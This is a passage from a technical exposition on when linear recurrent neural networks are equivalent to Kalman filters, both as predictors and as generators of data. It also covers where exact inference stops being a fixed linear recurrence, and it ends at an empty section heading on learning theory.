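This is the innovations form of a state-space model. The second equation gives e(t) = y(t) − V h(t). Substituting this into the first equation cancels the terms in UV and leaves h(t+1) = W h(t) + U y(t), which is the network again. So h(1) and the observations before time t determine h(t) exactly. Given these, the only unknown part of y(t) is e(t), which has mean zero and is independent of those observations, so the best prediction of y(t) is V h(t), the output of the network.

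When h(1) is unknown, a network started from zero still converges to the exact predictor if it is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of W is below one in absolute value. If two copies of the network receive the same observations but start from different hidden states, W multiplies the difference between their states at every step, and in a stable network that difference shrinks to zero. Every stable linear recurrent network therefore converges to the exact predictor of some linear-Gaussian process.

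The process itself need not be stable, since its stability depends on W + UV, not W. Barnett and Seth state the two requirements separately and assume both. With W = 0.4, U = 0.7 and V = 1, the effect of the network's starting point fades quickly, but W + UV is 1.1, so the data it predicts grow without limit.

In innovations form, the same random shock e(t) enters both equations. Economists call these single-source-of-error models, and *A Bayesian nonlinear stationary model with multiple frequencies for business cycle analysis* (2024) builds on them to describe business cycles. According to the paper, the state in such a model becomes observable once the starting state is given, unlike x, which stays hidden.

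A filter derived from an ordinary model also has an innovations form, with W + UV equal to A. For the running example, this form is h(t+1) = 0.8 h(t) + 0.4 e(t) and y(t) = h(t) + e(t), where e has variance 4. These equations generate observations with the same variance, 5.778, and the same correlations over time as the original model. The hidden variable h has a smaller variance than x, 1.778 compared with 3.778, because h contains only the part of x that past observations can predict.

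The converse guarantees only that a trained network is optimal for some process, which may not be the one that produced the data. For example, the filter with the slightly wrong gain of 0.4 from the previous section is a network with W = 0.48 and U = 0.32. It is the exact filter for a different system, in which Q is 0.82 instead of 1.36. Calling a network "a Kalman filter" because of its linear form is therefore nearly meaningless unless we specify the system.

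### Networks that need correlated noise

The innovations form also violates the introduction's assumption that the disturbance w and the measurement error v are independent. In this form they are U e(t) and e(t), which are perfectly correlated. This makes no difference for the running example, since a model with independent noises produces the same observations, but for other networks no such model of the same size exists.

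Take W = 0.9, U = −0.1 and V = 1. The network is stable, and W + UV is 0.8, so the process is stable too:

h(t+1) = 0.8 h(t) − 0.1 e(t)

y(t) = h(t) + e(t)

If e has variance 1, then h has variance 0.01/0.36 = 0.028. The covariance between neighbouring observations is 0.8 × 0.028 − 0.1 = −0.078, and it shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each additional step between observations. In a model with a single-number state and independent noises, the covariance between observations k steps apart would be Aᵏ C² Σ, where Σ is the variance of the state. A must be 0.8 to match the rate of shrinkage, but then all these covariances are positive. The process has negative covariances, so no such model can match it.

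The reason is that the network's gain is negative. Dividing U by 0.8 gives K = −0.125, so a reading above the prediction lowers the next prediction. If measurement error is independent of the disturbance, a high reading is always evidence of a high state, and the gain cannot be negative. Here a high reading is mostly error, and the shock that caused the error also lowered the state.

Desbouvries and colleagues work out the exact range for single-number states. When the factor is 0.8, the correlation between neighbouring observations can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9, but with independent noises it must be above 0 and at most 0.8. In terms of the weights, when W + UV is between 0 and 1, a one-unit network is the filter of a single-number model with independent noises only if W is at least zero and less than W + UV. The network with W = 0.9 fails this condition because its W + UV is 0.8.

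Allowing the state more dimensions removes the obstacle. Let the state consist of both h and e, and let the instrument measure their sum without error. The only noise is then the new value of e at each step, so there is no second noise for it to be correlated with. The Kalman filter for this larger model always predicts zero for the next e, and its prediction of h follows the original one-unit network. A trained network with negative gains may therefore still have learned a filter, but for a system that has more state variables than the network has units, or whose disturbance and measurement error are correlated.

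### What the fixed weights leave out

The network matches the filter only after the gain has settled. In the running example, the filter starts with a gain of 0.654, while the network always uses a gain of 0.5. The filter's predictions after the observations 3, 1 and 4 are 1.57, 1.02 and 2.02 respectively. The network, starting from zero, gives 1.20, 0.88 and 1.95.

Adding units would not fix this, because any linear network with fixed weights gives the newest observation the same weight, VU, in the next prediction at every time step. The filter's weight on the newest observation changes, from 0.8 × 0.654 = 0.523 for the first observation to 0.8 × 0.523 = 0.419 for the second. Training the starting value h(1) would not help either, because it changes the first guess but not the weights on the observations.

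The loss is small here, with a mean squared error of 4.284 instead of 4.197 for the second observation, but it can be large when the starting uncertainty is large. Suppose a radar first detects an aircraft at 10,000 metres. A filter with a very uncertain starting estimate moves that estimate almost all the way to the reading. The two-unit aircraft network, starting from zero, instead predicts a distance of 6,000 metres for the next second, growing by 1,000 metres per second.

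The network also does not track the covariance. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Universal Approximation of Bayesian Filters* (2022) defines the state of the full Kalman filter as the pair of mean and covariance, so a network that reproduces the whole filter has to update both. A linear network cannot do this because the covariance recursion divides by S(t). After the filter settles, the covariance is constant and could be recorded alongside the network, but it cannot be recovered from the weights. For example, multiplying both Q and R by 100 leaves the gain, and so every weight, unchanged, while the innovation variance rises from 4 to 400. The typical prediction error is then ten times larger, but the network gives no indication of this.

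One can estimate S afterwards by averaging the squared prediction errors. Uncertainty about the state is harder to recover because it depends on which model one assumes. In the running example, the state has an error variance of 2 before each observation. In the innovations form of the same process, that variance is zero once the filter has settled. Both models have the same network and the same S, so one cannot tell them apart by analyzing the network or its prediction errors.

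Some people still call the network a Kalman filter despite these omissions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Ben Amor and Ziel (2025) forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market. Their model adds up the outputs of a linear regression, a recurrent network with a nonlinear activation and a branch that they call a Kalman filter. This branch is a recurrent network with the activation removed, and its inputs include forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine as well as past prices. Ben Amor and Ziel say that it propagates no covariance and that gradient descent sets its weights, and they describe it as "a Kalman 'structure' rather than a fully probabilistic Kalman filter". Nevertheless, they later attribute its longer training time partly to "covariance updating", which the branch does not perform.

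Over three years of test data, adding the linear recurrent branch to the regression and nonlinear network reduced the root-mean-square forecast error from 29.49 to 28.43 euros per megawatt-hour. On its own, the linear branch had an error of 30.37, compared with 29.81 for the nonlinear network, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These results are not evidence for filtering, however, because the search over model settings chose one-day sequences for every recurrent model. If the hidden state starts at zero for each sequence, as is usual, W multiplies zero and the branch reduces to a linear regression on one day's inputs, with no earlier estimate to correct. For prediction intervals, Ben Amor and Ziel trained the combined model with a different loss function to output the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles directly. A Kalman filter would have calculated such intervals from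 S.

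## Linear networks as generators of data

A linear network can match the predictions of the settled Kalman filter. As a generator of data, it is equivalent to a linear-Gaussian system if the two give every sequence the same probability density. This depends on whether the network has a memory apart from the data it produces.

### Networks whose only memory is the data

In the generator of Valente and colleagues, with connection matrix J and Gaussian noise ε, the activity of every unit is an observation:

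y(t+1) = J y(t) + ε(t)

This sequence is Markovian, meaning that given y(t), earlier observations do not improve a forecast. The state x of a linear-Gaussian system is also Markovian, but the system's observations generally are not, because they include measurement error.

In the running example, suppose the latest observation is 4. If the filter had predicted 0, it now predicts 1.6 for the next observation. If earlier observations were high and the filter had predicted 3, it now predicts 2.8. A network of the form above makes the same forecast in both cases, so no choice of J can give the right distribution.

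Valente and colleagues therefore look for the closest substitute. They choose J and the covariance of ε so that any two neighbouring observations have the correct joint distribution. If Σ is the long-run covariance of the state, this first-order match has

J = C A Σ Cᵀ (C Σ Cᵀ + R)⁻¹

The factors after A are the gain of a Kalman filter at its first step, when it has seen no earlier data. The network thus applies this gain to every observation, as if each were the first. The rank of J, the number of its linearly independent columns, is at most the number of state variables. If three hidden variables drive the activity of 200 recorded neurons, J has 40,000 entries but a rank of at most three. Neuroscientists call such networks low-rank.

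In the running example, J is 0.523 and the noise has variance 4.197, the weight and mean squared error of the best prediction from a single observation. The network's mean squared error is therefore only 5% higher than the filter's, but the network is much worse as a generator. It gives the observations the right variance, 5.778, and the right covariance between neighbours, 3.02. But the covariance between observations two steps apart is 0.523 × 3.02 = 1.58 instead of 0.8 × 3.02 = 2.42, and at five steps it is 0.23 instead of 1.24.

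These errors all have the same sign, so they accumulate in long averages. The average of 1,000 successive observations has a variance of about 0.036 in the true system but only 0.018 in data simulated from the network, even though the network's one-step forecasts are nearly optimal.

### When one observation is enough

The first-order match becomes exact when a single observation reveals the state. Valente and colleagues identify two situations where this happens.

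One is observation noise orthogonal to the latent subspace, meaning that the errors never move the observations in a direction the state could move them. Suppose two instruments both measure the state of the running example and their errors are always equal and opposite. Averaging the two readings cancels the errors and gives x(t) exactly, so older readings don't improve the forecast. A two-unit network that multiplies this average by 0.8 and adds suitable noise therefore generates readings with exactly the right distribution.

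The other situation is the limit in which the number of observed units grows while the number of state variables stays fixed. If instruments measure the running example's state with independent errors of variance 2, their average becomes more accurate as instruments are added. The network's covariance two steps apart is 35% too small with one instrument, 15% with three, 2.6% with 20 and 0.5% with 100. Valente and colleagues found the same trend when they simulated hidden systems with 3, 20 and 100 observed units. The network's correlations died away too quickly with 3 units and almost matched those of the hidden system with 100.

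This limit suits recordings of many neurons, but it requires errors that average out. If all the instruments shared a single error, averaging over more of them would not reduce it.

### Recording part of a network

Valente and colleagues also convert in the other direction, from a network to a hidden linear system. In a network of 100 units whose J has rank one, each step forms one weighted sum of all the activities and adds it back to the units in fixed proportions. The rest of the activity is fresh noise. The hidden state then needs only two numbers. One measures activity along the pattern of weights in the sum, since this affects the next step. The other measures activity along the pattern of fixed proportions, since the effect of the previous step appears there. If the two patterns coincide, one number is enough. In general, a network of rank r needs at most 2r hidden variables.

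In the conversion, noise within the read and written patterns becomes the disturbance of the hidden system, and the remaining noise becomes its measurement error. The linear-Gaussian model requires the two to be independent, which they are if, for example, every unit has independent noise of the same variance. In that case, the measurement errors lie only in directions that the hidden state never uses. This is the orthogonal case again, so converting the hidden system back into a network loses nothing.

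All this assumes that one observes every unit. The running example itself shows what changes if one doesn't. Let one unit of a two-unit network hold the state x and the other hold the noisy reading y:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t)

y(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t) + v(t+1)

Together the two units form a Markovian network of rank one. An experimenter who records only the second unit gets the observations of the running example, which are not Markovian. The best network built from the recorded unit alone has weight 0.523, while a model with a hidden state reproduces the data exactly. Valente and colleagues conclude that, in general, a hidden linear system represents a partly recorded network better than a network of only the recorded units. This matters in neuroscience because electrodes record from a small fraction of the cells in a circuit.

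Later work has moved the recurrence into the hidden state. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) fits networks whose low-dimensional state evolves with its own noise. A separate model links that state to the recordings, for instance through a Poisson distribution for spike counts. Units can still correspond one-to-one to recorded neurons, but the network no longer has to use the recordings to carry information from one time step to the next.

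### Networks with a memory of their own

The innovations form from the previous section is also a linear network that generates data, and it matches the hidden system exactly. Unlike the networks of Valente and colleagues, it has a term W h(t), which carries information from old observations forward. Setting W to zero leaves y(t+1) = VU y(t) + e(t+1), which is their network with J = VU. In the running example, an exact match requires W = 0.4.

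Sagawa uses the settled Kalman filter as a generator in this way. The true state x appears nowhere in the procedure.

In *Recurrent linear models of simultaneously-recorded neural populations*, Pachitariu, Petreska and Sahani turned the same idea into a model that can be fitted to data. They began with the Kalman filter's formula for the probability of a sequence, held the gain and the innovation covariance constant from the first step, and treated both as free parameters instead of deriving them from Q and R. Because neurons produce whole numbers of spikes, they then replaced the Gaussian output with a Poisson one, which means the network is no longer equivalent to a hidden linear system.

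On recordings from motor cortex, the model of Pachitariu and colleagues described the data better than a hidden linear system with comparable outputs, and better than a model in which each neuron's firing depends directly on the recent spikes of all the others. Pachitariu and colleagues suggest that the hidden linear system may have done worse because it can only be fitted approximately when its outputs are Poisson, so the first comparison doesn't show that their network can represent more. The hidden state of their own model is a known function of the data, so they could compute the likelihood exactly and maximise it by gradient ascent.

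They also found that feeding the prediction error into the hidden state worked better than feeding in the observation. With Gaussian outputs this choice would make no difference, because the two forms are the same recurrence. With Poisson outputs the prediction passes through a nonlinear function before it is subtracted from the observation, so the two forms are not equivalent.

### The covariance-series test

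Desbouvries and colleagues place hidden Markov chains and recurrent networks in a single family, the generative unified model. In its linear-Gaussian version, with the weights named as before, the model is

h(t+1) = W h(t) + U y(t) + noise of covariance α

y(t) = V h(t) + noise of variance β

A hidden Markov chain has U = 0, so its hidden state moves randomly and the observations do not affect it. A recurrent network has α = 0, so its hidden state has no noise of its own. The unified model allows both noise and observations to affect the hidden state.

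Desbouvries and colleagues compare stationary sequences of single numbers, whose statistics are the same at every time. A stationary Gaussian sequence with mean zero is fully described by its covariance series r₀, r₁, r₂, …, where rₖ is the covariance between observations k steps apart. To find which distributions a model can produce, it is therefore enough to find which covariance series it can produce. Stochastic realization theory, a branch of systems theory that constructs state models from covariances, does this in two steps.

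The first step finds how many hidden variables the series needs. One writes r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on in a row, and below it the same series starting from r₂, then from r₃. For the running example this table begins

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | 2.42 | 1.93 |
| 2.42 | 1.93 | 1.55 |
| 1.93 | 1.55 | 1.24 |

Each row is 0.8 times the row above, so the table has rank one and a single hidden variable is enough. If the infinite table has infinite rank, no model in this family with finitely many hidden variables can produce the series.

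The second step checks whether the numbers can be the covariances of a random sequence. For instance, no random sequence has a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours that then shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each further step. The test is to find a covariance P of the hidden state that leaves a valid covariance for the noises. If such a P exists, the numbers are possible covariances, and each such P gives a different model of the same data.

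In the running example, P can take any value from 1.778 to 5.138. The original system, with independent noises, has P = 3.778. The settled filter in innovations form has the lowest value. The system with the highest value is also a network with α = 0, but its weights are W = 2.5, U = −1.7 and V = 1, and its output noise has variance 0.64.

This last network generates data with exactly the same distribution as the filter, but it is useless for prediction because any error in its hidden state grows by a factor of 2.5 at every step. If the correct hidden state were already known, the output noise would give a prediction error of 0.64, well below the optimal 4. But that state is a weighted sum of present and future observations, so nobody could calculate it from past ones. A network that matches a system as a generator therefore may not match the Kalman filter as an estimator.

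### Networks that start from zero

For a single hidden variable, the results can be mapped by two quantities, the correlation between neighbouring observations and the factor by which the covariance shrinks with each further step. The table adds recurrent networks to the ranges given earlier for a factor of 0.8 and omits uncorrelated observations.

| Model | Possible correlation between neighbours |
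|---|---|
| Unified model | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| Hidden Markov chain | above 0, up to 0.8 |
| Network with a random starting state | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| Network started from zero | 0.224 or 0.8 |

A hidden Markov chain or a network with a random start can produce the running example's correlation of 0.523, but a network started from zero cannot. For factors other than 0.8, the network started from zero can likewise produce only isolated correlations, while the other models can produce whole ranges. In *Comparing the modeling powers of RNN and HMM*, an earlier version of this analysis, Salaün, Petetin and Desbouvries (2019) attribute the network's extra restriction to the way people usually initialise it.

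If h is zero before the first observation y(0), it is U y(0) afterwards. For the settled filter of the running example, U y(0) has variance 0.4² × 5.778 = 0.924, while the settled variance of the hidden state is 1.778, so the sequence is not stationary at the start. The two variances are equal only for special weights. At a factor of 0.8 with V = 1, these are W = 0 and U = 0.8, which give a network without a separate memory, or W = 1.6 and U = −0.8, which give a hidden state that is unstable as a predictor.

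In a recurrent network with more than one hidden variable, the first observation is a single number, and every component of h is then a fixed multiple of it, so the components are perfectly correlated. In a stationary model with no surplus hidden variables, the components must vary at least partly independently. Desbouvries and colleagues conclude that no choice of weights lets the network produce such a series.

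This result applies only to a network that starts from zero and must be exactly stationary from the first step, so it does not mean that recurrent networks cannot represent most linear-Gaussian systems. If one instead draws the starting state from its long-run distribution, the innovations form gives an exact match in any number of dimensions. Desbouvries and colleagues note that even when the network starts from zero, the sequence becomes stationary in the limit. In the running example, the gap in the hidden state's variance is 0.85 after the first observation and is multiplied by 0.64 at each step, so ten steps later it is about 0.01. Anyone generating data can therefore discard the first few dozen values.

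Sagawa's work gives another way to measure the effect of the fixed start. A stationary Gaussian sequence of single numbers has the same probability density whether it is read forwards or backwards, so any average difference between the forward and backward densities must come from the start. For the first two observations of the running example, generated from a hidden state of zero, the average difference in log density is 0.4⁴/2, or 0.013, which would take hundreds of such pairs to detect.

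## Where exact inference stops being a fixed linear recurrence

In the running example, the settled filter needs only two constant weights because the model is known, linear and unchanging, and every observation arrives. The table shows how the exact posterior changes when one of these conditions fails, roughly in order of severity.

| Case | What the gain depends on | Estimate linear in the observations? | What an exact filter must store |
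|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, missing observations | Time and the pattern of gaps | Yes | Mean and covariance |
| Noise that changes in a known way | Noise levels so far | Yes | Mean and covariance |
| Unknown parameters from a short list | Observations | No | A mean, covariance and probability per candidate |
| Discrete hidden state | No gain | No | A probability per state |
| Linear system that switches modes | Observations | No | A list that grows at every step |
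| Nonlinear dynamics | Observations | No | Usually a whole distribution |

### Start-up and missing observations

During start-up, the gain falls from 0.654 to 0.5 in the running example and depends only on how many observations have arrived. Missing observations also change the gain. When a reading is missing, the filter predicts without correcting, which amounts to a gain of zero for that step. One missed reading raises the settled filter's variance before the next reading from 2 to 0.64 × 2 + 1.36 = 2.64. The gain is then 2.64/4.64 = 0.569 for that next reading and 0.511 for the one after it. After ten missed readings in a row, the gain for the next reading is 0.653, almost back to its start-up value.

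When a reading is missing, the network still needs an input, and zero is a bad choice. If the radar misses a reading when the aircraft network's hidden state is 9,800 metres and −200 metres per second, an input of zero changes the state to 3,720 metres and −1,180 metres per second. The right substitute is the network's own prediction of the reading, V h(t). The update then becomes (W + UV) h(t) = A h(t), which is the filter's prediction step. After the gap, the network of the running example still uses a gain of 0.5, while the exact filter uses 0.569, but this only raises the error variance after the next reading from 1.14 to 1.16.

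However, a linear network cannot make this substitution by itself. A second input could be 1 when a reading is missing and 0 otherwise, but the network would only add a fixed multiple of that input to its hidden state, while the filter has to switch from multiplying by W to multiplying by A. For any given pattern of gaps, the estimate is linear in the observations, but not in the pattern itself.

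This assumes that the gaps are independent of the state. If the radar loses aircraft beyond a certain range, a missing reading is evidence that the aircraft is far away, and the exact posterior is no longer Gaussian.

### Noise that changes in a known way

Suppose the measurement variance R in the running example rises from 2 to 8, and the instrument reports the change. If a network keeps its gain at 0.5, the variance P of its error in predicting the state settles where

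P = 0.64 (0.5² P + 0.5² × 8) + 1.36

which gives 3.14. The optimal filter lowers its gain to 0.247 and reaches 2.62. The difference is larger for the estimate of the present state, where the frozen network has an error variance of 2.79 and the filter 1.98. It is much smaller for the prediction of the next observation, 11.14 compared with 10.62, because measurement noise makes up most of both numbers. Someone who monitored only the network's prediction error would see it 5% above the optimum and could miss that the state estimate is 41% worse.

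The gain therefore has to depend on an input, the noise level. Computing it from the current noise level alone is nearly right but not exact, because the gain also depends on the filter's variance. At the first noisy reading the variance is still 2, so the gain drops to 2/10 = 0.2. As the variance adjusts, the gain rises to 0.230, then 0.241, and approaches 0.247. An exact network would need a second recurrence to track the variance, as some recent layers have, and would have to multiply the innovation by the resulting gain.

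### Unknown parameters

If the instrument does not report its noise level, the filter has to infer it from the observations. Magill (1963), in *Optimal Adaptive Estimation of Sampled Stochastic Processes*, solved this problem for parameters that come from a known, finite list and never change. The optimal estimator runs one Kalman filter for each candidate and averages their estimates, weighting each by the probability that its candidate is correct.

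For the running example with R equal to either 2 or 8, the two settled filters predict the next observation by

p₁(t+1) = 0.4 p₁(t) + 0.4 y(t)

p₂(t+1) = 0.602 p₂(t) + 0.198 y(t)

Their innovations e₁ and e₂ should have variances S₁ = 4 and S₂ = 10.62. Bayes' rule multiplies each filter's probability by the density it gave to the new observation:

wᵢ(t) = c wᵢ(t−1) Sᵢ^(−1/2) exp(−eᵢ(t)² / 2Sᵢ)

The factor c makes the two probabilities sum to one. The combined prediction is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂.

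The mixture is nonlinear even though each filter is linear, because the weights depend on the squares of the innovations. Suppose both filters predict 0 and both noise levels are equally probable. If the next observation is 3, the probability of the low noise level falls slightly, to 0.45, and the combined prediction for the following observation is 0.45 × 1.2 + 0.55 × 0.59 = 0.86. If the observation is 6, the probability of the low noise level falls to 0.09, because such a large error is unlikely under low noise, and the prediction is 1.29. A linear network's prediction would have doubled to 1.73. The variance of the predicted state now depends on the data too, and is 2.44 after an observation of 3 and 2.69 after an observation of 6.

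A recurrent network could compute this mixture by storing three numbers in its hidden state, namely the two predictions and the log odds between the noise levels. It can update the predictions linearly, but it must square the innovations to update the log odds and multiply the predictions by their weights to produce the output.

Magill proved that the weights converge with probability one to the correct filter if the candidate processes are ergodic, meaning that averages over one long record reveal their statistics. The estimator then becomes linear again. In the example, when the true R is 2, the odds in its favour grow by an average factor of about 1.2 per observation, and going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes roughly 24 observations. When the true R is 8, the factor is about 1.5 and it takes roughly 11 observations.

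Nonlinear inference can reduce the prediction error in this problem by only about 1%. The best linear estimator is the Kalman filter for the average noise variance, R = 5, because a linear estimator's error depends only on means and covariances. The filter has a gain of 0.324 and a mean squared error in predicting observations, averaged over the two noise levels, of 7.40. Knowing the noise level exactly would reduce this error to 7.31, so a network that ignored the noise level could still look almost optimal.

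Magill reports a much larger benefit. In one of his calculations, an enemy jams a signal with probability 1/11, and the adaptive estimator's long-run mean squared error is 75% lower than that of a filter that assumes no jamming. A single linear filter designed for the average noise would have been a harder test.

Later work uses the same bank of filters for other lists of candidates. *MM-KTD* (2020) applies it to the measurement variance in reinforcement learning. *Deep Learning based Estimation of Weaving Target Maneuvers* (2018) describes a bank in which each filter assumes a different weaving frequency for the target. *State Estimation* (2026) updates the weights of its candidate models by the same rule.

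When a parameter can take any value in a range, an exact bank would need infinitely many filters, so Magill suggested spreading a finite number over the range. Another approach is to estimate the parameter and compute the gain as if the estimate were exact. *Hidden AR Process and Adaptive Kalman Filter* (2023) does this for a single-number state, using an explicit formula for the settled gain. Magill objected that such methods can be optimal in the long run without being optimal for a short record, because they ignore the remaining uncertainty about the parameter.

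### Discrete hidden states

In a hidden Markov model with discrete states, the hidden state is one of a finite number of possibilities, such as "working" and "faulty", and it jumps between them at random. The posterior is then a list of probabilities. Write aᵢ(t) for the probability of state i after t observations, Zᵢⱼ for the probability of moving from state i to state j, and Lⱼ(y) for the probability of observation y in state j. The exact recursion, known as the forward filter, is

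aⱼ(t) = c Lⱼ(y(t)) Σᵢ Zᵢⱼ aᵢ(t−1)

The sum is a linear prediction step, like multiplication by A. The correction multiplies each probability by a likelihood, and c scales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose a system is either working or faulty, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 at each step, and a sensor reading is correct with probability 0.8. If the predicted probability of "faulty" is 0.5, a reading of "faulty" raises it to 0.8 and a reading of "working" lowers it to 0.2, a difference of 0.60. After a "faulty" reading, the next prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The two possible readings then change it to 0.92 or 0.42, a difference of 0.50. After another "faulty" reading, the difference at the next step is 0.39. In a linear network with fixed weights, the difference between the effects of two readings is the same at every step.

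One can postpone the normalisation by leaving out c and dividing by the total only when one needs a probability. The recursion is then linear in a, but its matrix changes with every observation, and the totals shrink towards zero until a computer can no longer represent them. In terms of log odds, each reading adds or subtracts a constant, log 4, but the prediction step is nonlinear unless the hidden state never changes. Hidden Markov data are therefore a useful test of whether a trained network has learned a nonlinear posterior.

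### Switching systems

A system can combine both kinds of state. For example, an aircraft may move linearly within each of several flight modes but switch between them at random. Murphy (1998), in *Switching Kalman Filters*, explains that the exact posterior is then impractical because each possible history of modes has its own Kalman filter. With M modes, the posterior after t steps is a mixture of Mᵗ Gaussians. If the noise level in the running example could switch between 2 and 8 at every step, twenty observations would require about a million filters. Magill's version needed only two because the noise level never changed. Exact inference also remains practical if one can observe the continuous state directly, since only the mode is then hidden.

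Practical switching filters keep the list short by discarding improbable histories or by merging several Gaussians into one with the same mean and covariance. Murphy notes that this is the closest single Gaussian by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The interacting multiple model filter merges estimates before each update, so it runs only M filters per step. Murphy cites proofs that merging errors stay bounded over time because the system's randomness spreads out the true distribution and makes it overlap with the approximation.

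Switching can also handle faulty readings. In the running example, replacing the third observation, 4, with 40 pulled the Kalman filter's estimate up to 20.7. Now suppose the instrument fails 1% of the time and has an error variance of 1,000 when it does. An innovation of 39 is practically impossible unless the instrument has failed, so the posterior probability of a failure is close to 1, and the estimate moves only from 1.02 to about 1.10. A linear filter can't discount the reading in this way, because its correction always grows with the innovation.

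### Nonlinear dynamics and several peaks

If the state evolves nonlinearly, or the measurement is a nonlinear function of the state, a Gaussian distribution over the state generally does not stay Gaussian. The extended Kalman filter replaces A and C with the derivatives of the nonlinear functions at the current estimate. Its gain therefore depends on the data, and a poor estimate produces wrong derivatives, which can make the next estimate worse. The unscented filter avoids derivatives by passing a few chosen points through the functions and fitting a Gaussian to the results. It usually captures curvature better, but it still approximates the distribution with a single Gaussian.

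A single Gaussian can fail completely when the posterior has several peaks. Suppose an accurate instrument measures the square of the running example's state and reads 9. If the starting distribution was symmetric around zero, the state is equally likely to be near 3 or near −3. The posterior mean is zero, where the state almost certainly isn't. If an extended filter's estimate is zero, its gain is also zero because x² has zero slope there, so the readings never change the estimate. The unscented filter has the same problem because x and x² are uncorrelated under a symmetric distribution. A network trained to minimise squared error in the state should also output zero at every step, because the posterior mean minimises that error. Predicting the next reading is a different task because it requires the size of the state but not its sign.

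A particle filter represents the posterior by many guesses at the state. It moves each guess according to the dynamics, adding random disturbances, and weights it by the likelihood of the new observation. It then usually copies high-weight guesses and drops low-weight ones. It can keep one cluster near 3 and another near −3, but it needs many guesses and its answers contain random error. Gustafsson and Hendeby, in *Filter Banks*, point out that a bank of Kalman filters can also represent several peaks. *Deep Rao Blackwellised Particle Filters for Time Series Forecasting* notes that in both Gaussian and sampling methods, the approximation errors from each step add up when forecasting far ahead.

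### Why more linear layers do not help

One might hope that a deeper linear network could handle these cases. Suppose the output of one linear recurrent layer, V₁h₁, is the input to another. The two hidden states together follow

h₁(t+1) = W₁ h₁(t) + U₁ y(t)

h₂(t+1) = U₂V₁ h₁(t) + W₂ h₂(t)

Two stacked linear recurrent layers, with recurrent weight matrices W₁ and W₂, are equivalent to a single linear recurrent network with a longer hidden state. The combined weight matrix has W₁ and W₂ on the diagonal and a block of zeros above it, so its eigenvalues are those of W₁ and W₂. Extra layers can give the network more kinds of memory, but if all layers start from zero, doubling every observation still doubles the output. This is not true of the mixture of two filters. A nonlinear function between the layers, or a gain that depends on the input, removes the restriction to linear outputs.

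### What nonlinear networks can represent

Nonlinear recurrent networks can approximate many of these filters. In *Recurrent Neural Networks and Universal Approximation of Bayesian Filters*, Bishop and Bonilla prove two results for networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

For almost any system and a fixed number of steps T, one result shows that some network approximates the posterior mean, or another chosen statistic of the posterior, as closely as one likes on average over those steps. The proof constructs a network that stores every observation and a step counter, then computes the statistic from this record. The network resembles the ten-unit network from the introduction, and its size grows with T.

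The main result is time-uniform, meaning that a single network of fixed size stays within a chosen root-mean-square error of the filter at every step, however long it runs. The network approximates the filter's update rule instead of storing all past observations. The theorem assumes that a finite list of numbers summarises the posterior and that the observations are stationary. The filter must also be contracting, which means that if two copies start from different states and receive the same observations, the average distance between them shrinks exponentially.

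Contraction matters because a network that imitates the update rule makes a small new error at every step. In the settled running example, each error shrinks to 0.4 of its size per step, so errors of 0.01 add up to at most 0.01/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.017. If they didn't shrink, errors of 0.01 in the same direction would add up to 10 after 1,000 steps. Bishop (2022), in *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, distinguishes approximating one step from approximating a whole trajectory. *Universal Approximation Theorems for Differentiable Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) proves only a one-step result for its version of the "deep Kalman filter", on a bounded set of inputs, and that result alone does not rule out growing errors.

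Bishop and Bonilla show that if every eigenvalue of A is below one in absolute value, the observations become stationary in the long run and the Kalman filter contracts. The result covers both the mean and the covariance, so a nonlinear network can also approximate the gain as it changes during start-up.

However, the published proof has a gap at start-up. Its error bound includes a constant that depends on how far the filter's starting state is from its long-run distribution, and a better network does not reduce this constant. In Bishop's version, the corresponding term decays exponentially, so the network can be arbitrarily accurate once the effect of the start has faded. One could probably cover the early steps by also requiring the one-step approximation to be accurate for the states that occur then.

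An unstable system can have a contracting Kalman filter, but the theorem no longer applies because the system's observations spread over an ever wider range. Bishop and Bonilla give the example of a unit that passes on an observation y by computing max(0, y + b) − b. This works until y falls below −b, when the output gets stuck at −b. Other rectified linear networks can avoid this problem by using two units to pass on any number exactly, as max(0, y) − max(0, −y). Such a network can therefore copy the settled filter of an unstable system without error.

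A trained network may not find that exact solution. Bishop and Bonilla trained small networks, with two hidden layers of seven units each, on simulated sequences of 20 steps and tested them on 2,000. When each step multiplied the state by 0.98, the difference from the Kalman filter did not build up, and the network came closer to the filter than a particle filter with 1,000 guesses did. When the factor was 1.001, the error eventually grew, because the test went far outside the training data. With a factor of 0.98, the state's standard deviation stays at about 5. With 1.001, it is about 7 after 20 steps and 170 after 2,000. Even in a linear network, W + UV would have to equal 1.001 exactly to keep the error from growing, because the growing state multiplies any discrepancy.

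For most nonlinear systems, it is hard to tell whether the filter contracts. According to *How to implement the Bayes' formula in the age of ML?* (2024), it is still an open problem to describe completely which systems have filters that forget their starting point at a uniform exponential rate. Magill's mixture fails this condition even though both of its filters are stable. If one of two copies of the mixture starts with zero probability on the true noise level, that probability stays at zero, and the copies never converge. A switching system fails a different assumption, because no fixed-length list summarises its exact posterior.

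Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Bishop and Bonilla call it "divorced from any training procedure". It does not give the number of training sequences needed or show that gradient descent will find the weights. The proof also relies on a network whose update magnifies differences no more than the filter's does, and Bishop notes that calculating how much a given network magnifies them is generally intractable. By the same argument, a network can also approximate a filter with the wrong gain, as long as that filter contracts, so the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce the right gain.

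## Learning theory on whether training finds the filter

Bishop and Bonilla's theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. For a linear-Gaussian system, a large enough linear network with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser would make the Kalman filter's predictions. Real training uses a finite record and gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Gradient descent can get stuck at weights that no small step improves, even if much better weights exist. Even a network that predicts perfectly may not contain the filter's estimate of the state.

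### A two-layer model on a window of observations

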